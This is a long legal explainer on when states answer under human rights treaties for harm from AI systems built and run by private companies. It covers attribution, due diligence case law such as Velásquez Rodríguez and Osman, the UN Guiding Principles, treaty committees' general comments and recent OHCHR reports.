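# State due diligence duties under human rights law for AI built and run by private companies

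## Why states answer for failing to prevent private harm

Human rights treaties bind states, not companies. They require states to protect people from harm by private parties, and the standard of effort they must meet is called due diligence. This duty matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because private companies build and run most AI systems. If an employer's screening software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the software's developer and the employer that deployed it may both have broken national law, but neither has broken a human rights treaty. The state may have broken one if it had no adequate law against such discrimination, never enforced the law it had, or left the applicants without a remedy.

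International lawyers developed this duty long before AI, in disputes over murdered officials and occupied embassies, and most of the rules still come from those cases.

### Whom the treaties bind

A state that ratifies a human rights treaty takes on obligations to the people within its jurisdiction, usually those on its territory. Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the parties to "secure" the Convention's rights to those people. Parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, and the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969 undertake both to respect the rights and to ensure them. Companies cannot ratify these treaties.

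Complaints under the European and American Conventions must likewise be directed at states. Under article 34 of the European Convention, a person can apply to the European Court of Human Rights only as the victim of a violation by a state party. Article 44 of the American Convention also requires a petition to concern a violation by a state party. A complaint that names an AI company as respondent is therefore inadmissible, however grave the harm, although in Europe a company can itself complain as a victim. The injured person can still sue the company in a national court for negligence, for discrimination or under data protection law, but her complaint to a human rights court must be that the state failed in its own duties to her.

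Several bodies supervise the treaties. Only the courts among them issue binding judgments.

| Body | Main treaty | Force of its decisions on complaints |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | European Convention on Human Rights | Binding judgments |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | American Convention on Human Rights | Binding judgments |
| African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights | African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights | Binding judgments |
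| Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | American Convention; American Declaration | Recommendations |
| African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights | African Charter | Recommendations |
| European Committee of Social Rights | European Social Charter | Findings without the force of a judgment |
| UN Human Rights Committee | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | "Views", not formally binding |
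| UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | "Views", not formally binding |

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, hears disputes between states and issues judgments that bind them. It also gives advisory opinions, which are not binding, though lawyers treat most of them as authoritative guidance. The law firm Simmons & Simmons described the court's July 2025 opinion on climate change that way in *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025).

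### Respect, protect and fulfil

Lawyers commonly sort a state's human rights obligations into three duties. The duty to respect forbids the state to violate rights itself, for instance by having police track peaceful protesters with facial recognition without a proper legal basis. The duty to protect requires it to prevent, investigate and redress harm to rights by private parties, such as a landlord who relies on a discriminatory tenant-scoring tool. The duty to fulfil requires it to provide the laws, services and money people need to enjoy their rights in practice, from schools to legal aid. This scheme came out of work on economic and social rights. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights set it out in its 1999 general comment on the right to food and said that it applies to every human right.

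European lawyers more often speak of negative obligations, to refrain from violating a right (the duty to respect), and positive obligations, to act to secure it (the duties to protect and to fulfil). The Council of Europe's guide for officials, *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, divides positive obligations into substantive and procedural ones. Substantive obligations concern the basic measures people need to enjoy a right, such as proper rules on police intervention. Procedural obligations concern what happens after a possible violation, above all an effective investigation.

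Positive obligations can apply even where the threat comes from a private party the state does not directly control. Human rights then influence the legal relations between private parties, which lawyers call horizontal effect. The Council of Europe considers this particularly important for AI because governments often buy AI systems from private suppliers or run them in partnership with companies.

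The UN Human Rights Committee limited the duty to rights that are "amenable to application between private persons or entities", in a 2004 general comment that Bonnitcha and McCorquodale quote in *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles*. The rights to privacy, life and equal treatment easily fit that description, since a company can invade someone's privacy, endanger their life or deny them equal treatment. The right to a fair criminal trial mostly does not, because companies do not conduct criminal trials.

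### When a company's act counts as the state's own

When a company causes harm, a state can be responsible in two ways, and a claimant has to know which one she is arguing. Either the law treats the company's act as an act of the state, which lawyers call attribution, or the act remains private and the state answers for its own failure to prevent it.

The rules for attributing conduct to a state are in the articles on state responsibility, adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. In its commentary on the articles, the Commission rejected making a state answer for every person and corporation linked to it by nationality or incorporation. It did so partly to confine responsibility to the state as an organisation and partly to recognise that private persons act on their own account. A developer's conduct is therefore not attributed to a state merely because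 the developer is registered there.

As an exception, Article 5 treats a company's conduct as the state's if national law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and the company is acting in that capacity at the time. The Commission's examples include private security firms that guard prisoners and a railway company with police powers. The railway's policing counts as the state's conduct, but its ticket sales do not. State ownership of a company, whatever the size of the stake, does not decide whether Article 5 applies.

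The Commission called the category in article 5 narrow, and it is narrow for AI too. A law that merely permits an activity, as part of the general regulation of the community, does not make the people who carry it out public authorities, so a licence to market a model would not make a company one. But if a statute gave a contractor the power to suspend welfare benefits, and the contractor used an AI system to exercise it, the suspensions would be acts of the state. Under article 7, this would be true even if the contractor exceeded its authority or ignored its instructions. If an official makes the decision using software the ministry bought, article 5 is unnecessary because the official is already an organ of the state.

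Article 8 covers private parties who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct that caused the harm. In the leading case, *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels it had armed and financed. The court held that heavy subsidies, and even general control over a highly dependent force, were not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" in *Tadić* (1999), but the Commission pointed out that the tribunal was dealing with individual criminal responsibility, not state responsibility.

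The same rule applies to state-owned companies, whose conduct is presumed to be their own. The Commission cited a case in which a state-owned oil company had seized property, but there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. By that measure, research grants, cheap computing power, defence contracts or a stake in an AI laboratory would not be enough to attribute the actions of the laboratory's models to the state. A model's actions would be attributable to the state if it ordered a platform to use the model to find and silence the government's critics.

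### When the failure is the state's own

Most harm from commercial AI will fall outside articles 5 and 8. In those cases, a state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. The Commission gave the example of private individuals who seize an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure as such, which remains a private act, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

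Bonnitcha and McCorquodale trace the due diligence standard to Roman law, which compared the conduct of a person who had caused accidental harm with that of a prudent head of household. They then follow it through the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius into international law. There it came to govern a state's duties concerning other people's conduct, chiefly duties owed to foreigners and foreign governments. In 1923 gunmen on Greek soil assassinated the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the border between Greece and Albania. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it "neglected to take all reasonable measures" to prevent it and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal.

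If a company's act is attributable to the state, the state is liable for it, and showing that it took care is generally no defence. If the act remains private, the state's liability depends on whether it took enough care to prevent the harm. The claimant also has less to prove about the connection between the state and the company. According to *Due Diligence Obligations of States Cooperating in Migration Management* (2025), a law clinic report from Roma Tre University, it is enough that the state has an actual capacity to influence the source of the risk, which is well short of the effective control that article 8 requires. The clinic was arguing for a position, and it was writing about states that fund foreign coastguards, but its reasoning also suits a government that can inspect, fine or license a developer without directing its work.

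### Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras

The best-known statement of this rule in human rights law is the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' judgment in the *Case of Velásquez-Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988). Martinez Tanoira and Zagaris noted in *Inter-American Court Finds Honduras Guilty of Disappearance* (1988) that it was also the Court's first direct verdict against a member state.

Honduras accepted the Court's jurisdiction on 9 September 1981. Three days later, heavily armed men in civilian clothes, driving a car without licence plates, kidnapped a student named Manfredo Velásquez from a parking lot in downtown Tegucigalpa. He was still missing when the Court gave judgment nearly seven years later and presumed him dead. Between 100 and 150 people disappeared in Honduras from 1981 to 1984, many of them in much the same way. People filed two criminal complaints over his disappearance and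 applied for three writs of habeas corpus, which should have forced the authorities to produce him. The courts processed none of the writs, and nobody was punished. When the government eventually offered an investigation, it assigned the work to the armed forces, who were themselves accused.

The Court based its reasoning on article 1(1) of the American Convention, although the Inter-American Commission, which had brought the case, had not alleged a breach of that article. The judges held that the duty to "ensure" rights requires a state to organise the whole apparatus of government so that it can secure those rights in law. They concluded that a state must therefore prevent, investigate and punish violations, restore the right where possible, and compensate the victim. The government must also act in a way that makes its laws effective, because having good laws does not by itself satisfy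 the duty.

The judges also wrote that a state can be responsible for an illegal act that is not directly attributable to it, either because a private person committed the act or because nobody knows who did. The state is then responsible "not because of the act itself", but because it lacked due diligence in preventing the violation or responding to it. Its responsibility does not depend on the wrongdoer's intent or identity. The state must investigate seriously, as its own duty, without waiting for the family to supply the proof. If the authorities let private parties violate rights with impunity, they are in a sense helping those parties.

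Honduras was responsible on both grounds. The Court found that agents acting under cover of public authority had taken Velásquez, so it could have decided the case without addressing private persons. But it added that the failure of the state apparatus to act would have been a breach even if nobody had proved the agents' part in the crime. Lawyers therefore cite the judgment against states whose own officials only failed to act. The judgment is a limited guide to AI because Honduras had done practically nothing to meet its duty. It offers little help with a government that has passed a law and set up a regulator but still has not prevented the harm.

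The International Court of Justice's climate opinion is a closer parallel than a kidnapping case for lawful businesses with harmful side effects. The court advised that a state may be responsible if it shows too little diligence towards private emitters within its jurisdiction, for instance by never adopting "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to curb them, as quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). Although emissions come from many companies at once, most of them acting legally, the court still located the wrong in the missing regulation. The court also applied law other than human rights treaties, so the opinion supports an argument by analogy about AI but is not a precedent for it.

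### Effort and outcome

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which means the state must make proper efforts but does not guarantee the outcome. *Mapping out due diligence in regional human rights law* (Malaihollo and Lane, 2024) repeats the usual comparison with a doctor, who must treat the patient with sufficient care but need not cure her. Requiring a state to prevent every violation by every private party would impose an impossible burden. The judges in *Velásquez Rodríguez* accepted that a particular violation does not by itself prove that the state failed to take preventive measures, and that an investigation that finds nothing may still have been a proper one.

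It follows that an AI system can injure someone without any breach by the state. Whether a state can be in breach before anyone is injured is less settled. Roma Tre University argues that it can, because the obligation concerns conduct. But article 14(3) of the Commission's articles places the breach of a duty to prevent a given event at the moment the event occurs, and the International Court of Justice took that view of the duty to prevent genocide in 2007. Much depends on how one describes the duty. It is hard for a state to breach a duty to stop a particular disaster before the disaster happens, but a state with a duty to have working laws and supervision is in breach for as long as it lacks them. The Inter-American Court came near to this when it held that subjecting a person to official bodies that torture with impunity is itself a breach, even if those bodies never physically harm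 that person.

Some positive obligations require a result. Malaihollo and Lane give the example of putting human rights standards into domestic law, and they warn against treating every positive obligation as one of due diligence. A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* reports that the International Court of Justice drew a similar line in its climate opinion, classing the duty to adopt national policies as one of result and the duty to cooperate in developing technology as one of conduct. If a government is obliged to pass a law against discriminatory automated hiring, trying to pass one is not enough. Once the law exists, the government's duty to have inspectors enforce it is one of reasonable effort.

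What counts as reasonable effort depends on what the authorities knew or should have known about the risk, and the European Court gives states some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, in choosing their means. Malaihollo and Lane see a purpose in this vagueness, because it leaves the detailed rules to states, which know their own laws and institutions best. The vagueness also makes breaches harder to prove. Searching for the term "due diligence" is an unreliable way to find the relevant cases, since both regional courts usually decide whether a state did enough without using the term. *Volodina v. Russia*, a 2019 European judgment, does use it.

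### The other due diligence

In business, due diligence means something different. Before one company buys another, its advisers review the target's contracts, debts, staff and pending lawsuits. The buyer carries out this process in its own interest. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011 adapted the idea into corporate human rights due diligence, the steps by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for its own effects on human rights.

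In *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles*, Bonnitcha and McCorquodale complain that the Guiding Principles use due diligence to mean both a process that companies follow and a legal standard of conduct, without explaining how the two relate. They would apply the legal standard only to a company's responsibility for harm by third parties. A company that caused harm itself would be responsible even if it had followed careful procedures. John Ruggie, who wrote the principles, rejected this proposal in a 2017 reply. He objected to applying a model made for states to transnational companies, and he thought the change would leave companies with fewer responsibilities to provide a remedy.

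A claim against a state must assess the state's diligence separately from the company's. A developer that tests its model scrupulously and publishes the results does not discharge the duty of the state where it operates if that state has no regulator, no applicable law and no court that will hear a complaint. If a state has legislated sensibly and inspected often, but a deployer deceived the inspectors, the state may well have met its standard even though the deployer's process failed.

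## What the UN Guiding Principles and UN bodies ask of states

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the UN's main statement of what governments should do about harm caused by companies. Ruggie wrote them as a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. The Council consists of 47 governments, unlike the Human Rights Committee, whose independent experts monitor compliance with the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Human Rights Council (2021) encouraged states, which it called "the primary duty-bearers", and technology companies to apply the principles to new digital technologies.

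Ruggie divided the 31 principles among three pillars. The first is the state's duty to protect people from human rights abuse by companies. The second is the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, which they meet partly through corporate human rights due diligence. He chose the word "responsibility" because the treaties do not bind companies. The third pillar is access to a remedy for victims, and both states and companies have tasks under it.

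The Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law, as Ruggie wrote in their introduction. A principle therefore binds a state only so far as a treaty or other binding law already requires the same thing. The wording is a rough guide to which principles reflect binding law, since states "must" do what Principles 1 and 25 describe but "should" do what the others recommend.

### Laws, guidance and the "smart mix"

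Principle 1 applies the duty from *Velásquez Rodríguez* to business: states must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model turns down applicants from one ethnic group far more often than others with similar finances. To prevent this, the state would need a discrimination law that covers automated decisions and a regulator able to test such models before anyone complains. To investigate, the regulator would need access to the model and its records. It could then punish the bank with a fine, and the rejected applicants should get redress through fresh decisions and compensation for any money they lost.

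Under Principle 3, states should enforce the laws that require companies to respect human rights, and periodically check whether those laws are still adequate. They should ensure that other business laws, such as company law, do not hinder companies from respecting human rights. They should also give companies guidance, and encourage or, where appropriate, require them to report how they deal with their effects on human rights. A 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council applied the reporting recommendation to digital technology, on the grounds that disclosure would make it easier to compare what companies do about the risks.

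The periodic check of existing laws is important for AI because legislators wrote many labour and discrimination laws for human decision-makers. In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, gives examples of governments filling this gap. Portugal amended its Labour Code in 2023 to apply equal treatment rules to decisions based on algorithms. New York City requires independent bias audits of AI systems that inform employment decisions. A bill in the Philippines would let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable.

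In his commentary on Principle 3, Ruggie advised states to consider a "smart mix" of measures, national and international, mandatory and voluntary. For AI, a government might ban some uses, require audits of others, publish guidance for small firms and buy only from suppliers who disclose their test results. The phrase doesn't specify the proportions, so governments can say they follow it whether they favour binding or voluntary rules. But a purely voluntary approach is hard to defend under Principle 3, which first recommends that states enforce laws. The Working Group put the number of AI-related standards worldwide at more than 1,000 and saw a recent shift from voluntary guidelines to binding rules.

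### When the state owns, hires or buys

Principles 4 to 6 deal with companies that have a closer link to the state. Under Principle 4, states should take additional steps to prevent abuse by companies that they own or control, or that receive substantial support from state bodies such as export credit agencies. Where appropriate, these steps include requiring human rights due diligence. A government's stake in an AI laboratory that it controls is therefore a reason to demand more of the laboratory, although the stake alone does not make the laboratory's conduct attributable to the state.

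Principle 5 says states "should" oversee private firms that provide public services, but the law already requires them to. The Human Rights Committee held in *Cabal and Pasini v. Australia* (2003), a complaint about a privately run prison, that contracting out detention did not absolve the state of its obligations under the Covenant. If a city pays a company to run its homeless shelters and the company allocates beds with an AI system, the city still has to supervise how the system treats people.

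Under Principle 6, states should promote respect for human rights among the companies they do business with. Procurement gives states some leverage to do this, but the Working Group found that this leverage is weaker for AI than it looks. Only a few large businesses design and develop AI systems, which limits the choice of supplier and can leave an agency dependent on one of them. Officials also tend to know less about the technology than vendors do and have little time to question vendors' claims.

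Standard contract terms can help with this. Chile's standard tender documents ask AI suppliers for statistical measures of fairness, analyses of bias and additional data protection. The European Union produced model clauses for public buyers in 2023. Such terms do little where the purchase is secret. The Working Group criticised the EU's AI Act for exempting law enforcement and migration authorities from publishing their use of high-risk systems in a public database.

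### Access to a remedy

Under Principle 25, states must take appropriate steps to ensure that victims within their territory or jurisdiction have access to an effective remedy. Under Principle 26, they should also reduce legal and practical barriers to going to court, such as high costs and the lack of a way to combine many small claims. AI adds another barrier, because a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model scored her, or may have no way to find out why it scored her badly.

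GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025), a summary of the Council's debate on the procurement report, reports that the Working Group's chair, Lyra Jakulevičienė, called for shifting the burden of proof to AI providers. A provider would have to show that its system had not discriminated. The Guiding Principles contain no such rule, but adopting one would be one way for a state to carry out Principle 26, because the provider usually holds the evidence.

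| Principle | What states are to do | Does binding law already require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies | Yes, under the duty to protect |
| 3 | Enforce and review laws, give guidance, encourage or require reporting | In part: treaties require adequate laws that work, but seldom guidance or company reports |
| 4 | Take additional steps over companies the state owns or supports | Mostly not, beyond the ordinary duty to protect |
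| 5 | Oversee companies that provide public services | Yes, where the service affects treaty rights |
| 6 | Promote respect for human rights through public purchasing | Mostly not, although the state answers for its own use of what it buys |
| 25 | Ensure access to an effective remedy | Yes, for instance under article 2(3) of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights |
| 26 | Reduce barriers to the courts | In part: a barrier that makes the remedy ineffective breaches the treaty |

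### What the treaty committees require

The committees that supervise the UN treaties publish their interpretations in documents called general comments. Four of these matter most for private AI.

The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 31 (2004) is the basic text on private parties. The Committee accepted that the Covenant has no direct horizontal effect in international law, so one private person cannot rely on it against another. But a state can violate the Covenant if it permits harm by private parties, or fails to exercise due diligence to prevent, punish, investigate or redress it. The Committee added that states must protect people from discrimination in areas of ordinary life such as work and housing. Employers and landlords now use AI to screen applicants.

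General Comment 36 (2018), on the right to life, requires states to take measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private persons and companies, as long as those measures do not impose a disproportionate burden on the state. It adds that a state may violate the right to life even if nobody dies. On that reading, a government could be in breach for leaving a dangerous AI product on the market, even if the product had not killed anyone. The comment addresses AI directly only once, where it says that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless they have established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law.

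The Committee applied these ideas to lawful businesses in *Portillo Cáceres v. Paraguay* (2019). Large soybean farms had sprayed pesticides near a rural community. One man died, and other residents fell ill. Paraguay had environmental rules but did not enforce them. Citing General Comment 36, the Committee found that Paraguay had violated the right to life and the right to privacy, family life and home. The Committee made this finding under a human rights treaty, so it bears more directly on harm from commercial AI than the climate opinion does.

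In General Comment 24 (2017), on business activities, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote that the duty to protect includes adopting a legal framework that requires companies to carry out human rights due diligence. This goes further than the Guiding Principles, under which such a requirement is only one of the measures a state might choose. The rights at stake include those to work, housing, health and social security, so the comment would apply to an insurer that uses AI to refuse coverage for treatment.

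General Comment 25 (2021), from the Committee on the Rights of the Child, is the most specific about technology and expressly includes AI in the digital environment it covers. Under it, states should require companies to assess their effects on children's rights and publish the assessments, and should prohibit by law the profiling of children for commercial purposes. A government applying the comment to a companion chatbot would have to examine how the product collects and uses what children tell it, as well as the content of its replies.

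General comments do not bind states. Article 40 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights authorises the Human Rights Committee to issue them but does not oblige states to accept them. In *Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice said that it did not have to follow the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant, but should give it "great weight" because the parties had set up the Committee to supervise the treaty. In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), however, the court departed from another UN committee's view that differences of treatment based on nationality can amount to racial discrimination.

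A general comment is therefore most persuasive where it stays close to the treaty and courts agree with it. General Comment 31's account of harm by private actors satisfies both conditions. The requirement in General Comment 24 that states pass laws on corporate human rights due diligence is less secure, because many states parties have no such law and do not appear to think they are in breach.

The relevance of each general comment also depends on whether the treaty it interprets binds the state in question. Most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, and neither country has ratified all three treaties. The United States has ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (General Comments 31 and 36), but not the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (General Comment 24) or the Convention on the Rights of the Child (General Comment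 25). China has ratified the other two but not the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

### The UN reports on AI

In 2021, before the current generation of chatbots, Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, at least until adequate safeguards were in place (Computer Weekly, *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*). She also called for a ban on AI applications that could not comply with human rights law.

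The Working Group's 2025 report (A/HRC/59/53) draws on interviews, consultations and more than 75 written submissions. Its scope is narrower. It covers states and businesses that buy or use AI but do not develop it, and it concentrates on systems built for specific tasks. It is therefore a better guide for a ministry buying fraud-detection software than for a government deciding how to regulate the developer of a general-purpose model. However, the Working Group noted that the duty to protect applies at every stage of an AI system's life.

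The experts wrote that some AI systems are fundamentally incompatible with human rights and that current laws set no absolute limits. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their own observation that the EU's AI Act bans certain systems. They probably meant that the Act's impact assessments do not lead to a prohibition when the results are bad. They also objected that the Act lets companies export systems banned inside the EU.

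The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) covered the companies that develop AI in a separate 2025 report, A/HRC/59/32. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the report recommended that states require corporate human rights due diligence throughout the AI lifecycle and ensure effective remedies. It also drew attention to the often exploitative conditions of workers who prepare data for AI systems.

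A year later, OHCHR published its most detailed account of the state's own duty. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) gives the publication date as 18 June 2026, and García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, a University of Valladolid commentary, identifies the report as A/HRC/62/33. OHCHR treated due diligence for AI as an application of an existing standard in international law. In its view, the new difficulty is meeting that standard when systems are opaque, work at great scale, consume large amounts of personal data and depend on suppliers in several countries.

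OHCHR argued that these difficulties call for more effort by states. A state's duty covers risks that it knows or ought to know about, and researchers have already documented biased algorithms and automated errors. As García Salamanca explains, OHCHR concluded that governments can no longer credibly claim ignorance of such risks. This argument is convincing for discrimination in hiring or welfare, where the evidence is extensive, but less so for failures that nobody has yet seen.

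The report calls on states to regulate developers, deployers, data brokers and infrastructure providers effectively and to require them to carry out human rights due diligence, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy.

Each kind of company would have to check different things. A developer can test a model for discriminatory errors before releasing it, a deployer can monitor how it treats real applicants or patients, and a data broker can account for where its personal data came from. The duty is hardest to define for infrastructure providers. A company that rents out computing power may not know what its customers are running, and requiring it to find out could threaten their privacy. A state would have to decide how much such a company must find out about what its customers are doing.

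CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that OHCHR recommends states require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in real use. In higher-risk settings, regulators should have powers to investigate and enforce, including the power to order an independent audit. People should be able to contest AI-assisted decisions and have a human review them. OHCHR also recommended public registers of the AI systems that governments use. According to the Padova centre, OHCHR also wants states to stop companies from using excessive trade-secret claims to block access to justice.

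For policing, border control, welfare and military uses, OHCHR relied on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious harm. On this approach, a state that cannot effectively reduce the risks in these areas should not use the system, or should prohibit its use. Bachelet asked for something similar in 2021, but OHCHR now presents it as part of the state's existing due diligence obligation. Whether human rights law requires this much precaution is disputed.

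### How governments responded

The Council debated the Working Group's report on 19 June 2025. Most of the governments that spoke welcomed it or supported its general aims. Estonia, speaking for the Nordic and Baltic countries, backed the Guiding Principles as the basis for companies' responsibilities, and Switzerland welcomed the call for prohibited uses. In *UN Human Rights Council 59* (2025), the UK government said it expected all businesses to carry out human rights due diligence. It also pointed to its standard for publishing how public bodies use algorithms, which central government must follow when a tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public.

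Governments disagreed about how binding the rules should be. In GCHRAGD's summary, Egypt spoke of "voluntary implementation" of the Guiding Principles, while Cambodia called for "binding adherence" to them. Bolivia, Chile, Cuba and Malawi were among the states that supported a binding instrument on business and human rights. Russia said universal rules for AI belonged in another forum.

The sharpest objections came from countries that the report had criticised. China opposed the report's comments on Chinese facial recognition. The Indian delegate agreed that companies and governments should build the Guiding Principles into AI practice, but rejected as unverified a claim that India used AI to flag human rights defenders (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, *Statement by India during the Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group*, 2025). Governments can easily support the Guiding Principles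 in general, so these exchanges may better indicate how states will react when someone applies the standards to them.

According to GCHRAGD's summary, the United States did not speak in the discussion of how to regulate leading AI developers. It has more influence over those companies than any other country, but President Trump had ended its participation in the Council that February.

Less than three weeks later, on 7 July, the UN Human Rights Council adopted *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), the resolution that led to OHCHR's 2026 report. Forty states had sponsored the draft, including Brazil, France, Singapore and South Korea, and it passed without a vote. This means that no state insisted on opposing the text, not that every state accepted in advance what OHCHR would later write.

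The 2026 report on AI was one of more than 60 that the Human Rights Council considered in just over three weeks at its 62nd session. The Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank, did not mention it in its *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). The group complained that states spend too much effort developing human rights norms and too little applying them at home.

### Does soft law create a duty?

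Lawyers call documents like these "soft law" because they influence conduct without binding anyone. The obvious objection is that nobody can sue a state for breaching the Guiding Principles or ignoring an OHCHR report, and a government that prefers not to regulate AI can praise both without acting on them. García Salamanca similarly criticizes the 2026 report because OHCHR recommended that states use its advisory services but proposed no binding way to make unwilling states comply.

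Campaigners in the 2025 debate disagreed about whether this is a flaw. The Sikh Human Rights Group argued that relying on state regulation without binding obligations for transnational companies lets them act with impunity. The Institute for NGO Research wanted to keep the Guiding Principles as a tool for cooperation and accused some UN experts of turning them into a punitive framework.

The state's duty to protect comes from the treaties, so the objection is right only about the documents taken alone. Because the treaties leave open what counts as reasonable effort, courts and committees must look elsewhere for the detail, and soft law is one source. A woman rejected by a biased hiring system could not bring a claim for breach of Principle 3, but she could argue that her state violated article 26 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees equal protection against discrimination.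 She could cite Principle 3 and General Comment 31 to show what a diligent state would have done. The UN reports would also help her prove that the government should have known about the risk.

The Human Rights Committee used General Comment 36 against Paraguay, and the Inter-American Court has drawn on the Guiding Principles in its judgments. Legislatures have also used the Principles, notably in the EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence, which García Salamanca lists among the regulatory models in OHCHR's report. Such legislation creates ordinary legal obligations for companies, whatever the status of the text that inspired it.

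In *Milieudefensie v. Shell* (2021), the District Court of The Hague used the Guiding Principles to interpret the standard of care in Dutch civil law, and ordered Shell to cut its net carbon emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. In November 2024 the appeal court agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but overturned the order, because it could not determine a specific percentage for one company. The case concerned a company's duty under national law, but a claimant against a state could face the same difficulty. A court might rely on soft law such as the Guiding Principles to find that the government had to regulate an AI risk, but be unable to determine how strict the regulation had to be.

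## When the duty arises: known, foreseeable and uncertain risks

A state's duty to act against a private danger depends on what its authorities knew, or should have known, about the risk. How much they had to know varies with the duty the claimant relies on. The operational duty requires specific steps to protect identified people at known risk, for instance a police guard for a witness whom a gang has threatened. The regulatory duty requires adequate laws, supervision and enforcement for a risky activity, and it applies before anyone can tell who the victims will be.

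Most of the leading cases concern the right to life, under Article 2 of the European Convention. The European Court reasons similarly about pollution under Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. The tests are harder to apply to discrimination by software, where nobody's life is in danger, but a court would still ask what the authorities knew.

### A known threat to a known person

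The operational duty comes from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, had become obsessed with his pupil Ahmet Osman, and in March 1988 he shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family complained that the police had missed a series of warnings.

Under the Court's test, a state breaches its duty only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people from someone else's criminal acts, and failed to take measures within their powers that, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid it. The British government argued that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count, but the Court rejected this as too rigid. It also limited the duty. Police resources are finite and human conduct is unpredictable,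 so not every claimed risk to life requires action, and the police must respect the rights of suspects.

The Osmans argued that the police could have searched the teacher's home, had him detained under mental health law or looked harder for him after he disappeared. The Court rejected their claim because it could not find any decisive stage at which the police should have known that the family's lives were at risk, and it was not convinced that these steps would have stopped him. English judges have since applied the test strictly. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes Lord Phillips, who read *Osman* as requiring "a very high degree of risk".

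A case involving AI could meet this test if a man told a chatbot that he was about to kill his former wife, and the company passed the conversation to the police. The police would then know who was in danger and from whom. If the company's software flagged the conversation but no employee read it, the police would not know about the threat and would probably owe her no operational duty. Most AI risks fit the test poorly because, although a developer that releases a model to millions of people may endanger some of them, neither the developer nor the government can identify them in advance.

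### Dangerous activities and unnamed victims

For risks of that kind, the regulatory duty matters more. The European Court of Human Rights set it out in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a case about a slum beside a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. On 7 May 1991 experts reported that the tip had nothing to prevent an explosion of methane from the rotting waste. Several authorities had the report by the end of the month, but nobody installed a gas-extraction system. The methane exploded on 28 April 1993 and killed nine of Mr Öneryıldız's relatives.

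Turkey argued that it had to take preventive measures only if the danger was immediate. The Court answered that a state's primary duty is to have laws and administration that deter threats to life. This duty applies to any activity, public or private, that could endanger life, and especially to activities that are dangerous by nature. Turkey therefore needed effective rules for rubbish tips, whether or not anyone could predict who would die in an accident.

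The Court also found that the authorities should have taken practical steps at this particular tip. It used the language of *Osman*, but described the people at risk only as "a number of persons living near" the site. A claimant in an AI case could try to define a group in the same way, for example as the patients of a hospital that uses a faulty diagnostic system. One part of the reasoning would be harder to apply to AI, because the Court stressed that the Turkish authorities had set up and authorised the tip themselves, whereas most AI products reach the market without approval from any public body.

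In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights extended the duty to natural hazards. Mudslides had struck the area around the Caucasus town of Tyrnauz every year since 1937. According to the judgment, a mudslide badly damaged the town's protective dam in August 1999. Ten days later, the head of a state agency that monitored such hazards wrote to the regional president asking for emergency repairs and an early warning system. A large mudslide devastated the town the following July. The Council of Europe's *In practice, the right to life includes…* reports that the survivors complained that the authorities had ignored the warnings, and that the Court found a violation of the right to life.

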